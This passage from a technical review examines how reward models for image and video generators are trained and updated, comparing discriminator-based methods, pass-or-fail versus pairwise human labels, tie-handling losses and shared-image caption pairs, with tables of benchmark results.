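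The comparison with fixed DINO similarity comes closest to isolating the effect of the discriminator, because both methods use the same network and reward closeness to reference images. But a similarity score differs from a discriminator even when neither is updated, and the ablations don't include a discriminator trained once and then frozen. Mao and colleagues also report an 85.3% win rate on aesthetics when training for legible text. That experiment combined a fixed text-recognition reward with similarity to a target image, so the result isn't evidence for updating the reward model.

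### Imitating a stronger generator

Adv-GRPO is partly distillation, since SD3 learns from images that a better generator made. Flow-GRPO with PickScore doesn't use those images, so Adv-GRPO's wins over it may be due to the images as much as the method. Supervised fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it also uses the images, and Adv-GRPO still beat it more than 70% of the time.

The reward also follows the targets' style. With anime or science-fiction images as targets, the DINO version moved SD3 towards those styles. This helps a studio that wants a particular look, but when Qwen-Image makes the targets, its usual style counts as quality. A developer who already has the best generator available would need targets from another source, such as selected photographs.

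*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about updating. It trained FLUX.1-dev to imitate 13,000 images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, one per prompt, and compared several methods on the same data. UniGenBench measures how well images follow their prompts.

| Method | Steps | UniGenBench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
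| Fixed reward model | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Fixed reward model | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Online DPO | 400 | 62.83 | 10.73 |
| Updated discriminator, by gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Updated discriminator, by score | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

The fixed reward model was trained on the same images and helped at first, but by step 400 the generator was worse than after plain fine-tuning. This did not happen with the updated discriminators. "By gradient" means the discriminator's gradient flows directly into the generator, as the gradient of the fixed reward model in the table did. "By score" means the generator receives only the score, as in GRPO.

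Online DPO, which uses no discriminator and treats every target as preferred to every current output, achieved 85% of the best method's gain on UniGenBench. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the targets with fresh outputs, so this simpler method is worth trying first. All these results rely on automatic measures, and the differences may look larger or smaller to people.

In the same experiments, DINOv3, a newer version of DINO, worked about as well as larger backbones when the generator received only the score. It reached 64.23 on UniGenBench, compared with 64.75 for a vision-language model that also takes the prompt as input. When gradients flowed from the discriminator into the generator, DINOv3 was the weakest of the three backbones tested.

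The score-based version improved faster but collapsed after about 450 steps, while the gradient-based version kept improving for 2,000. Updating the reward model removed one cause of failure, but long training runs could still collapse.

### AdaGen: adjusting the sampling instead

*AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an updated discriminator to train a small policy network while the generator stays frozen. The policy network sets the generator's sampling settings at each step, such as how much noise to remove and how strongly to apply guidance.

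Ni and colleagues first tried to optimise FID directly. FID is computed over thousands of images at once, so it gives little information about which choices improved a particular image, and training the policy on it failed. A simpler version, with the same settings for every image, reached a low FID of 2.56, but many of its images looked poor. Using ImageReward as the reward produced better-looking images but little variety. They therefore trained a discriminator on real and generated images alongside the policy, which gave a better balance of quality and variety.

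With four sampling steps, the policy lowered the FID of the generator DiT-XL from 9.71 to 5.31, and with 16 steps from 3.31 to 2.19. FID measures closeness to real photographs, not human preference. The failure with FID doesn't extend to all distribution-wise rewards. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) used one successfully by scoring subsets of images against a larger generated set, which it refreshed every ten steps.

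AdaGen's discriminator loss shouldn't be used as printed, because it has no lower limit. The discriminator is meant to minimise log r(generated) + log(1 − r(real)), where r is the probability that an image is real. The first term goes to minus infinity as r(generated) approaches zero. Ordinary binary cross-entropy has the same aim without this problem.

AdaGen's training also became unstable when the number of sampling steps rose from 8 to 32, apparently because of how the policy explored rather than because of the reward model. The policy added independent noise to its settings at every step, which made them jump around. Ni and colleagues fixed this by setting each step's value to 80% of the previous value plus 20% of the new proposal. When joint training fails, it's therefore worth checking the generator's side as well as the discriminator.

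After training, the discriminator can also select images. For one generator, keeping the best image after three extra attempts lowered FID from 2.28 to 1.81, but with six extra attempts FID rose again to 1.90. Selecting strongly on an imperfect score probably reduces variety, even when no weights change.

### Video

Video generators can raise a reward by producing clips that barely move. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B against a fixed reward model that scores the generator's internal representation without turning it into pixels. After 1,000 steps, the reward had risen from 0.64 to 0.74, but the share of clips with clear motion had fallen from 68% to 28%.

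Updating the reward model wasn't enough to keep the generator from producing still clips. In one run, 84% of generated clips had motion at step 350, 71% at step 400 and 17% at step 450. The generator's loss had a target score of 0.9, but the updated reward model gave both real and generated clips about 0.55. The generator could never reach the target, so the loss kept changing it.

CoRe stops rewarding a generated clip once it scores as high as the reference clip for the same prompt. It also pulls the generated clip's features towards those of the reference clip and continues ordinary training on the reference clips. The reward model learns from rejected clips as well as preferred ones:

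loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(generated)) − 0.5 · log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)).

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses. The second trains the reward model to distinguish good clips from bad ones when neither comes from the current generator, so looking real isn't enough for a high score. The second term needs preference pairs, which Su and colleagues took from VideoDPO.

After 600 steps, 87% of clips showed motion, although similar runs in the appendix reached only 82% to 85%. The total VBench score rose from 83.96 to 84.92, but the score for the frames' technical quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4. No people judged the clips, so it isn't clear whether viewers would accept the drop in frame quality.

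*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of updating on video. Its reward comes from discriminators based on pixel motion. The researchers trained Stable Video Diffusion with and without updating these discriminators and evaluated it on VBench. In the full method, updating raised the appearance score from 82.48 to 83.63 and lowered FVD from 460 to 402, but the motion score fell from 89.31 to 86.98 and the overall score stayed the same. Before training, the generator had an appearance score of 83.68 and an FVD of 396, so updating mostly prevented damage that training would otherwise have caused.

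Ye and colleagues also found that the discriminator's raw logit worked better as a reward than its probability. When the discriminator is confident, its probabilities cluster near 0 or 1, and the differences between clips become tiny. Their method subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so those differences stay tiny.

FAIL also raised the VBench score of a video model, Wan2.1-1.3B, from 68.53 to 75.71, using clips from a larger model as targets. Supervised fine-tuning reached 73.02. *AdvDMD* (2026), which builds on Adv-GRPO, uses a continually updated discriminator to train image generators that need only a few sampling steps.

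### Signs to monitor during training

The reward curve is hard to interpret when the reward model changes during training, because a score of 0.8 at step 500 may not mean the same as 0.8 at step 100. A builder can save a fixed set of outputs and targets at the start and rescore them with each new version of the reward model. If some human comparisons can be held out of training, the reward model's pairwise accuracy on them should stay steady. If it falls, the reward model is losing its ability to judge quality as it learns to recognise the latest outputs.

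Several other measurements can give early warning:

- **The gap between outputs and targets.** Compare their average scores on the same prompts. In CoRe's run with a fixed reward model, generated clips scored 0.12 above real ones at the start and 0.24 above them by step 1,000. A growing gap is more worrying than a positive one, since Adv-GRPO's outputs scored above the targets throughout and people still liked them.
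- **The variety of the outputs.** Su and colleagues measured the distance from each clip's features to its ten nearest neighbours, relative to the same distance among real clips. This ratio fell from 1.16 to 0.76 in the first 500 steps, while frame quality fell by less than one point.
- **The discriminator's accuracy on images it hasn't trained on.** Near 50%, its scores are mostly noise, which GRPO then amplifies. Near 100%, it may have found a shortcut such as file compression.
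- **Measures that fail in opposite ways.** Clips that stop moving score higher on consistency between frames, so track consistency and motion together. For images, track prompt-following alongside aesthetics.

A person should also look at samples generated from the same prompts and starting noise about every 50 steps. In CoRe's unstable run, the share of clips with motion fell from 71% to 17% in 50 steps, so saving a checkpoint only every 500 steps would have missed the best version.

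## Collecting pass or fail labels and choosing a loss for them

A target set shows what good outputs look like, but it doesn't identify which of the generator's own clips have defects, such as a melting face or a ball that falls upwards. A person has to look for these, and the simplest way to record the result is to mark each clip pass or fail. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) trained video reward models on labels of this kind.

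Their annotators watched one video and gave it a pass or fail on each of three criteria:

- Subject deformity covers wrong anatomy, and faces or limbs that melt, flicker or change shape between frames.
- Physical plausibility covers motion, gravity, collisions, and materials such as water and cloth.
- Semantic alignment covers everything the prompt asked for, including style and camera movement.

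If a prompt asked for a red bicycle, a clip of a blue one in beautiful evening light would pass the first two criteria and fail the third. A single comparison with another clip would have merged all three into one choice. The annotators labelled 250,000 videos for training and 50,000 from other generators, such as Veo 3, for testing. The videos came from 20,000 prompts.

### How far annotators agreed

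Lian and colleagues had five annotators label a sample both ways. Two annotators gave the same answer 77.3% of the time for single videos and 54.7% of the time for comparisons. Some of that agreement is luck, and more of it when there are fewer options to choose from. Fleiss' kappa, whose formula Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, set out for their own annotators, corrects for this:

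κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often annotators used each option. Kappa was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, came out the same to two decimals.

Solving the formula for Pₑ gives chance agreement of 55% for single videos and 30% for comparisons. That difference is slightly larger than the 23-point gap in raw agreement, so the raw percentages are very weak evidence of which task is more reliable. Chance agreement can't fall below 50% with two options or 33% with three, so the comparison task must have had at least four, perhaps with separate answers for "both good" and "both bad". If one annotator chose "A is better" and another chose a tie, that counted as a full disagreement. A fairer test would compare pass or fail labels with a forced choice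 between two videos.

The sample was also small. Alpha includes a correction for sample size that kappa lacks, and the tiny differences between the two imply about 75 single videos and 60 pairs. By a rough estimate, the gap of 0.14 in alpha is less than two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that single labels are more consistent.

Training the annotators may matter as much as the format. Cheng and colleagues had five people watch two videos at a time and rate each on a three-point scale. The annotators practised on batches of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements until agreement stopped improving. They then reached a kappa of 0.68 on another 1,000 pairs.

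Consistent labels aren't always the most useful. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, the same annotators compared pairs of videos and scored each video from 1 to 5. At every dataset size, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the comparisons beat a model trained to predict the scores. On a separate benchmark, the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on motion quality (73.5% against 65.6%), but only slightly more accurate on fit to the prompt (71.6% against 71.0%). The paper's explanation is that annotators can often tell apart two videos they gave the same score. The paper didn't test pass or fail labels, but those discard even more of the differences between videos.

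### VisionReward's checklist

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, used many narrow yes-or-no questions, 61 for images and 64 for videos, instead of three broad ones. Annotators chose from graded options, and the researchers converted each choice into several yes-or-no answers. For example, the options for image clarity ranged from "very clear" to "completely blurry". An image marked "clear" got a no for "Is the image very clear?" and a yes for the three easier questions, such as "Does the image avoid being blurry?"

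This produced about 5 million answers for 81,000 images and videos. The answers come from roughly 1.5 million human choices, with 18 graded choices per image and 20 per video. Annotators agreed on 89% of the answers, but many of the questions are easy. For example, if 95% of images aren't completely blurry, two people who said so at random 95% of the time, without looking, would agree about 90% of the time. The 89% therefore isn't comparable with SoliReward's 77%.

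Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the questions, using about 187,000 of the answers, chosen so that yes and no were about equally common for each question. The reward is a weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the model answers yes to question i and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights to human comparisons by logistic regression, which amounts to the Bradley-Terry loss with the answers as features. Whenever a weight came out negative, they set it to zero.

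Fitting about 60 weights takes few comparisons. Accuracy on HPDv2's test set was 77.6% with 200 pairs, 80.3% with 500 and 81.3% with 4,000, and another 4,000 pairs did not improve it. Teaching the model to answer the questions takes much more work. Once that is done, a studio could probably refit the weights to its own taste with a few hundred comparisons.

The weights also show in advance where a generator might exploit the reward. For images, the question about matching the prompt has a weight of 2.35, and the next largest weight is 0.58, for the image not being empty. For videos, all four questions about how much the subject moves have a weight of zero, so a clip with a motionless subject loses nothing on them. When Xu and colleagues trained CogVideoX-2B by DPO with this reward, the model's dynamics score fell from 0.047 to 0.036, even though they used only pairs in which one video was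 at least as good as the other in every category. On a larger model, the score fell from 0.053 to 0.042 with this rule and to 0.034 without it, so the rule reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Simple questions can still be too hard for the model. It was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were essentially correct, and 37% of the time about whether a video fully obeyed the laws of physics. Before collecting thousands of labels for a criterion, a builder should check on a small set that the backbone can learn to detect the defect.

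### Turning labels into pairs

Lian and colleagues object that a weighted checklist gives only discrete scores, which limits how finely it can rank outputs. To get a continuous score, they turned their pass or fail labels back into pairs. They treat every pass as better than every fail, and any two passes as a tie.

Turning pass or fail labels into pairs makes a small set of labels look large. Fifty passes and 50 fails give 50 × 50 = 2,500 win-lose pairs and 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 ties, but these 3,725 pairs still contain only 100 human judgements. If an annotator fails one good video by mistake, that video wrongly loses in 50 pairs, and adding more pairs from the same labels doesn't average out the mistake. Lian and colleagues drew 350,000 win-lose pairs and 150,000 ties from their 250,000 videos, so each video appeared in about four pairs on average.

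The two videos in a pair can come from different prompts. Annotators don't have to decide whether a bicycle is better than a mountain, because they have already judged each video against the same criterion. This avoids the main practical doubt about Sun and colleagues' cross-prompt theorem. Pairing across prompts also uses more of the labels. If 80% of videos pass and each prompt has two videos, only about 32% of prompts will have one pass and one fail, and same-prompt pairing would produce no win-lose pairs from the rest.

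Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were about as accurate as those trained on same-prompt pairs. For physics and deformity, accuracy on held-out videos was 76.7% with either kind of pair. On other generators' videos, it was 79.5% with cross-prompt pairs and 79.2% with same-prompt pairs, and a mixture of the two did about as well. Cross-prompt pairs help by using labels that would otherwise be wasted, which matters most when there are only one or two videos per prompt.

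A model trained on cross-prompt pairs can also learn to judge the prompt instead of the video. Suppose half the videos show bicycles and 90% of them pass, while the other half show hands and 10% of them pass. A model that gives every bicycle video one score and every hand video a lower one would order 81% of win-lose pairs correctly, tie on 18% and get 1% wrong. Its accuracy is 90% if ties count as half correct, yet it can't distinguish two videos made for the same prompt, so it is useless for best-of-N selection and GRPO. Held-out accuracy should therefore be measured on same-prompt pairs, even when the model is trained on cross-prompt pairs.

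### A loss with ties

The Bradley-Terry loss pushes passes above fails but puts no limit on how far apart two passes may be. If a fail scores 0, passes at 3 and 9 both give a loss close to zero. Lian and colleagues worry that the very high scores will go to passes with some superficial feature the reward model happens to associate with success, and that the generator will then learn to produce that feature. Their loss therefore includes the ties:

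loss = −μ log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the first video's score minus the second's. When a pass meets a fail, μ is 1 and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When two passes meet, μ is 0.5, as if each had won half the time. A tie costs 0.69 when the scores are equal, which is the minimum, and 1.13 when they differ by 2. At that difference, a tie pulls the two scores together about three times as hard as a win-lose pair pushes its scores apart (the slopes are 0.38 and 0.12).

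*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, whose reward model later papers call VideoAlign, uses a different loss for ties. It gives three outcomes their own probabilities:

- P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ)
- P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The constant θ sets how common ties are, and both VideoAlign and Reward Lightning use θ = 5. The VideoAlign paper misprints the formula for the probability that A wins, and the printed version can never exceed one fifth. With equal scores, the model predicts a tie 67% of the time and a win for each side 17% of the time. When A's score is higher by 2, it predicts a win for A 60% of the time, a tie 38% and a win for B 3%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's choice, so when the annotator chose a tie, the loss is 0.41 at equal scores and 0.97 at a difference of 2.

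VideoAlign's ties came from people who watched both videos and judged them equally good. Training on these ties helped the model recognise ties but did little to improve its ranking. For visual quality, accuracy over all three outcomes rose from 52.3% to 60.5%, while accuracy on pairs with a clear winner fell from 77.1% to 76.3%.

Cheng and colleagues derived ties from annotators' separate ratings of the two videos in a pair. They added up each video's three ratings, counting text alignment and motion twice and visual quality once, and called a difference of 1 or less between the totals a tie. A one-step difference in motion alone is therefore enough for a win, but one in visual quality alone is a tie. They discarded pairs in which neither video was at least acceptable on all three ratings, which removes most ties between two bad videos.

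SoliReward leaves out ties between failed videos. One video may fail because a hand has six fingers for half a second, and another because a whole body dissolves. Treating them as equal would teach the reward model to ignore how severe a defect is, and a weak generator needs that information to improve.

Lian and colleagues suggest asking whether two videos that both pass are equally good or differ only negligibly. This is often true for deformity, because a body without visible errors can't be much more correct. For beauty, a pass only means that the video met a minimum standard, so treating two passing videos as a tie would erase real differences.

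### The test against cross-entropy

Pass or fail labels can also train a single-output classifier directly, with binary cross-entropy and no pairs. Lian and colleagues tried both this and adding cross-entropy to their own loss. They then used most of the resulting reward models to train the video generator HunyuanVideo with GRPO.

| Reward model trained on | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
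|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass-fail pairs | 77.63% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pass-fail pairs and all ties | 77.78% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Pass-fail pairs and ties between passes | 78.48% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| The same, plus cross-entropy | 78.32% | 0.883 | 0.115 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 75.99% | Not tested | Not tested |

No people judged the results. The benchmark VBench2 automatically measures human fidelity, which covers anatomy, clothing and identity, and VideoAlign scores motion quality.

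The first four accuracies are too close to separate the methods. Elsewhere the paper reports the best accuracy as 78.27%, with identical generator results, so a difference of 0.2 points means little. The generators differ more. Adding cross-entropy cut the improvement over the original generator by half in motion quality and by 30% in human fidelity. The version with cross-entropy still beat plain pass-fail pairs on human fidelity but did worse on motion quality. Each row appears to be a single training run, so the ranking of the middle rows could easily change.

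The third row gives some support for leaving out ties between fails. But that run used 150,000 extra fail-fail pairs and apparently also VideoAlign's three-outcome loss, so either could have caused the weaker result.

Cross-entropy alone was 2.5 points less accurate. In contrast, classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models in Sun and colleagues' text experiments when labels were noisy. The two sets of experiments also differ in nearly everything else, including the labels, the backbone and the type of output. SoliReward's setup is closer to what a video developer would use, but its result is a single comparison, and it did not train a generator with the cross-entropy-only reward model. A classifier with slightly lower accuracy might still give a usable reward.

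*DreamTrue* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pass or fail labels without pairs. The model predicts "none" or "defective" on three dimensions for generated videos of robots, and it learned from one annotation per video. The developers then kept it frozen while they trained the generator. They didn't compare this approach with a pairwise loss.

### Whether smaller margins explain the result

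Lian and colleagues think cross-entropy hurts because it shrinks the margin, the average gap between the scores of passes and fails. The margin was 3.72 with their loss, 2.97 with cross-entropy added and 1.75 with cross-entropy alone. In their view, cross-entropy squeezes the scores into two clusters, so they no longer reflect small differences between videos.

The size of the margin can't be the reason by itself. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves every advantage exactly as it was. What matters is how the scores are spaced relative to each other within a group. Suppose a group has three clean videos and one deformed one:

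| Scores (three clean, one deformed) | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 9, 3, 3, 0 | 1.61, −0.23, −0.23, −1.15 |
| 3.2, 3, 3, 0 | 0.68, 0.53, 0.53, −1.73 |

In the first row, training makes two of the clean videos less probable because one outlier raises the mean. In the second row, training makes all three clean videos more probable and concentrates on making the deformed one less probable. The training signal is better in the second row, even though the gap between the average clean video and the deformed one is smaller.

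This example supports using ties between passes, and it fits the paper's observation that ties reduce the advantages of the top-ranked videos. But it also puts two of the paper's explanations in tension, because it says ties help by bringing good videos' scores closer together, yet it blames cross-entropy's worse results on a similar narrowing of scores.

Looking at what each loss is trying to learn may resolve this. Let qᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would pass video i. The ideal score under cross-entropy is the logit log(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)). Now take the pairs in which one of videos i and j passed and the other failed. The probability that i is the one that passed is

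qᵢ(1 − qⱼ) / (qᵢ(1 − qⱼ) + qⱼ(1 − qᵢ)) = σ(logit qᵢ − logit qⱼ)

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the same logits as scores. So with unlimited data, cross-entropy and plain pass-fail pairs should learn the same scores, apart from a constant. The differences in practice must come from limited data or details of the training. One such detail is a "reward margin" of 3.0 in SoliReward's training settings, which doesn't appear in the published loss. If the pairwise loss required passes to beat fails by an extra 3 points, that alone could account for its larger margins.

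Ties change the ideal scores, mainly for videos that most annotators would pass. Without ties, the ideal gap between two videos that 90% and 60% of annotators would pass is 1.79. If tie pairs are included as often as they occur naturally, the ideal gap for that pair on its own falls to 0.65. For two videos that 40% and 10% would pass, the gap only falls from 1.79 to 1.56, because they rarely both pass. Adding cross-entropy pulls the good videos' scores back towards the wider spacing, so it may undo part of the ties' effect. That would explain the drop in motion quality without involving the overall margin, but nobody has tested it. A builder could check this by dividing the spread of scores among passes for the same prompt by the gap between passes and fails.

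When a group contains only clean videos, their scores may differ only by noise, which GRPO then amplifies. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead of the group's, as Ban and colleagues do, would reduce this problem, and so would skipping groups whose scores barely differ.

### When to ask for pass or fail

SoliReward doesn't show that pass or fail labels work with little data. It used 250,000 labelled videos, more than the 182,000 pairs that VideoAlign's annotators compared, and it reports no results with fewer labels. Labelling that many videos on a single criterion would take about 700 hours at ten seconds per video. DreamTrue's reward model used about 36,500 videos, roughly a seventh as many as SoliReward, including about 4,300 real recordings.

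Pass or fail labels suit defects that people can recognise without seeing another output, such as an extra limb, a missing object or misspelled text. They require only one output per prompt, and an annotator has only one clip to watch per judgement. They also measure the share of a generator's outputs that are acceptable, which comparisons do not.

A reward model trained with a pairwise loss doesn't learn the fixed standard behind pass or fail labels. HunyuanVideo's clips averaged 4.56 on SoliReward's score before any training, so zero doesn't separate passes from fails on that score. Anyone who needs a cut-off should either set it on held-out labels or train with cross-entropy, which puts zero at a 50% chance of passing.

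Comparisons suit qualities that vary by degree, such as beauty, lighting or how natural a movement looks. They also become more useful as the generator improves. A pass or fail label carries at most one bit of information when half the videos pass, 0.47 bits when 90% pass and 0.29 bits when 95% pass. At those higher pass rates, most labels are passes the builder could have predicted, and the remaining differences are between good videos. The builder can then make the criterion stricter or start collecting comparisons.

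Annotators can also combine the two kinds of label by first rejecting defective outputs, then comparing only the passes for the same prompt. Every pass still counts as better than every fail, and the human choices replace the assumed ties where good outputs differ. For a first attempt, a pilot in which several people label about 100 outputs both ways, with two options in each format, would show which format gives better agreement per hour. The same pass or fail labels can train both a classifier and a pairwise model, so trying both losses takes some computing time but no further human work.

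## Adding supervision without new human comparisons

Pass or fail labels still require a person to look at every output. But some of what a reward model has to learn is factual, such as whether a picture shows three dogs or four, and researchers have already labelled large image collections with such facts for other purposes. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su and colleagues turned several of these collections into training pairs because they had found that human comparisons alone made a reward model worse at recognising what is in a picture.

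### Visual understanding lost in preference training

In their test, the reward model scores the same image with two captions, one right and one wrong, and passes if the right caption gets the higher score. Because the image is the same, its beauty can't decide the result. In Winoground, one of eight such tests, the two captions describe the same things in different arrangements. In WhatsUp, they differ in where an object is. PickScore got 54.6% on Winoground and 50.6% on WhatsUp, and guessing gives 50% on both.

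HPSv3 did better, with 66.9% and 85.9%, but the vision-language model it started from scored higher. HPSv3 gained 10.2 points over that model on ImageRewardDB (ImageReward's dataset) but lost 16.6 points on Winoground and 11.0 on WhatsUp.

Part of the gap in this comparison may come from a difference between versions, because Su and colleagues took the backbone to be Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas *HPSv3++* gives it as the older Qwen2-VL-7B. Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence. They trained Qwen3-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, only on ImageRewardDB's human pairs. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average on the eight visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The average for another small backbone, SmolVLM2-2.2B, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%.

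The likely cause is that the two images in a preference pair usually differ in style, defects and content at once. A model can predict many of the choices from style and defects alone, and the loss doesn't penalise it for getting worse at counting.

### Three remedies that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried standard ways to stop a network from forgetting. For their baseline, they retrained the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B's language model and left its image encoder unchanged.

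One remedy is to change the network less. Low-rank adaptation freezes each weight matrix and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of 4 million. Rank 8 preserved slightly more visual understanding than the baseline but lost some preference accuracy. Using rank 2 or retraining only the last four layers preserved a little more understanding and lost a little more accuracy. All three scored far below the original model on the visual tests. Early checkpoints did worse on these tests than later ones, so stopping sooner wouldn't have helped.

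Another remedy is to average the weights of the original and the retrained model:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · original + λ · retrained.

Preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, which is the retrained model with no merging. Visual understanding was lower than a straight line between the two models would predict, and was especially poor at small λ. The merged model took its scoring head from the retrained model. At small λ, that head received features quite unlike those it had learned to score, which may explain some of the damage.

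The remaining method trains the probability of a "Yes" answer instead of adding a head. It preserved most of the visual understanding, but its preference accuracy was 2 points lower than with a head. The published loss may contribute to this gap because it applies the sigmoid to the difference between two probabilities. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer an image can't exceed σ(1) = 0.73, however obvious the choice. Training the logit of "Yes" would remove this limit, but Su and colleagues didn't report trying it.

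### Shared-image pairs

Their solution changes the data. A shared-image pair, which they call a CrossPair, has one image and two captions, of which only one is right. (A cross-prompt pair is different, because it has two images as well as two prompts.)

To see why this helps, split the score of image x for prompt c into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c).

Here a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures whatever makes it score well regardless of the request. The remainder, m(x, c), measures how much better or worse the image scores for this particular prompt. In an ordinary preference pair, the Bradley-Terry loss sees the difference

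r(x₊, c) − r(x₋, c) = [a(x₊) − a(x₋)] + [m(x₊, c) − m(x₋, c)],

and it can become large through either bracket. In a shared-image pair with right caption c₊ and wrong caption c₋, the difference is

r(x, c₊) − r(x, c₋) = m(x, c₊) − m(x, c₋).

The image-only term a(x) appears in both scores and cancels, which leaves the loss −log σ(m(x, c₊) − m(x, c₋)). Training can lower this loss only by raising the score of caption c₊ relative to that of c₋.

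A photograph of three dogs can be paired with the captions "three dogs" and "four dogs". A reward model that can't count gives both captions the same score, so the loss is 0.69, however attractive the photograph is. If the model learns to score the correct caption 1.6 higher, the loss falls to 0.18.

In an ordinary pair for the prompt "three dogs", the preferred image might show three dogs in lovely light and the rejected one four dogs in flat light. If the light alone puts the preferred image 1.5 points ahead, a model that can't count has a loss of only 0.20. Learning to count adds 1.6 points to that lead, as before, and lowers the loss by 0.16, to 0.04. On the shared-image pair, it lowers the loss by 0.51, so that pair provides a much stronger training signal for counting.

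Because a(x) cancels, a model also can't learn from shared-image pairs which of two images looks better. Training therefore has to include ordinary pairs as well, which do constrain a(x).

The derivation also leaves room for a shortcut, because a score that depends only on the caption doesn't cancel. If the wrong captions are less plausible than the right ones, a model can often tell them apart without the image. For example, changing "a cup on a table" to "a cup under a table" produces a rarer caption. Using each caption as the right one for one image and the wrong one for another can prevent this. Training a model on the captions alone would show how much of a shortcut remains.

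### The training mix and its effect

Su and colleagues converted five existing datasets and added them to ImageRewardDB.

| Source | Pairs | Images | How the wrong caption differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | 10,318 | Photographs | The count is off by one |
| SpatialSense | 9,712 | Photographs | A spatial relation is reversed |
| CLEVR | 8,750 | Rendered shapes | Two objects swap attributes |
| VSR | 6,664 | Photographs | A spatial relation is reversed |
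| ColorSwap | 2,000 | AI-generated images | Two objects swap colours |
| ImageRewardDB | 119,765 | AI-generated images | Not applicable (human comparisons) |

The 37,444 converted pairs make up 24% of the mix. People did much of the original labelling, but nobody had to repeat it. Although some labels now come from a different source, every pair still uses the same head and Bradley-Terry training loss.

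The next table gives accuracies for Qwen3-2B before training, after training on the human pairs alone, and after training on the full mix. HPSv3 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than a million human pairs.

| Test | Before training | Human pairs only | Full mix | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 66.9% |
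| WhatsUp (position) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% | 85.9% |
| CVBench, relations | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| CVBench, counting | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% | 62.7% |
| Average of eight visual tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% | 76.5% |

Adding the converted pairs did not reduce preference accuracy, and it returned the visual average to its earlier level. Counting ended up well above the original model's score, which offset Winoground, where the model recovered only about half its loss. The converted pairs lowered the score on CVBench's spatial relations, although the mix contains more than 16,000 pairs on that skill. With SmolVLM2, the full mix recovered about 60% of the drop in the visual average.

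These tests have the same form as the converted pairs, so they favour the method. In use, a reward model must compare two images generated for the same prompt. Su and colleagues tested this on MJ-Bench, where people had marked which of two generated images fits the prompt better. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with human pairs alone to 68.0% with the full mix. On prompts about actions, it rose from 61.5% to 68.4%, even though none of the wrong captions had been about actions.

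The new model's better judgement also makes it better at selecting images. On GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear, the image it selected from 50 generated by SD-Turbo was correct for 64.5% of prompts, against 62.4% for the runner-up, HPSv3. With images from FLUX.1-Schnell, the figures were 78.1% and 75.7%, and the runner-up was plain CLIP, which has had no preference training. When there were few images to choose from, the lead was within sampling noise.

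The converted pairs made a much bigger difference in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations. Its GenEval score reached 61.5% with the reward model trained on the full mix, but fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at the end with the one trained only on human pairs. They had set the generator up to produce fairly poor images at first, so it had a lot of room to improve. Automatic aesthetic scores were about the same with either reward model, but no people compared the results.

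To separate the effect of the pairing from that of the extra data, Su and colleagues also trained Qwen3-2B on the human pairs while teaching it to answer ordinary questions in text from the same five datasets, such as how many dogs there are. Its visual average was 82.2%, so more than half of the improvement over human pairs alone came from the extra data rather than the pairing. Its preference accuracy was a point lower, at 65.2%. Shared-image pairs are still better, and they are simpler because they need no second loss. They also work with backbones that can't write text.

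The model learned something from the converted pairs that it hadn't learned from the human ones. But every run here used all 119,765 human pairs, so it is still unknown whether converted pairs could replace some of them.

### Training on images without labels

HPSv3++ goes further and trains partly on images that nobody has labelled for any purpose. Its training has two stages, and the first is an ordinary use of human comparisons with a safeguard against forgetting. At each step the developers compute two gradients, g on a batch of new pairs and h on a batch of old ones from HPDv3. If the two agree (g · h > 0), they apply g as it is. Otherwise they remove the part of g that conflicts with h:

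g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h.

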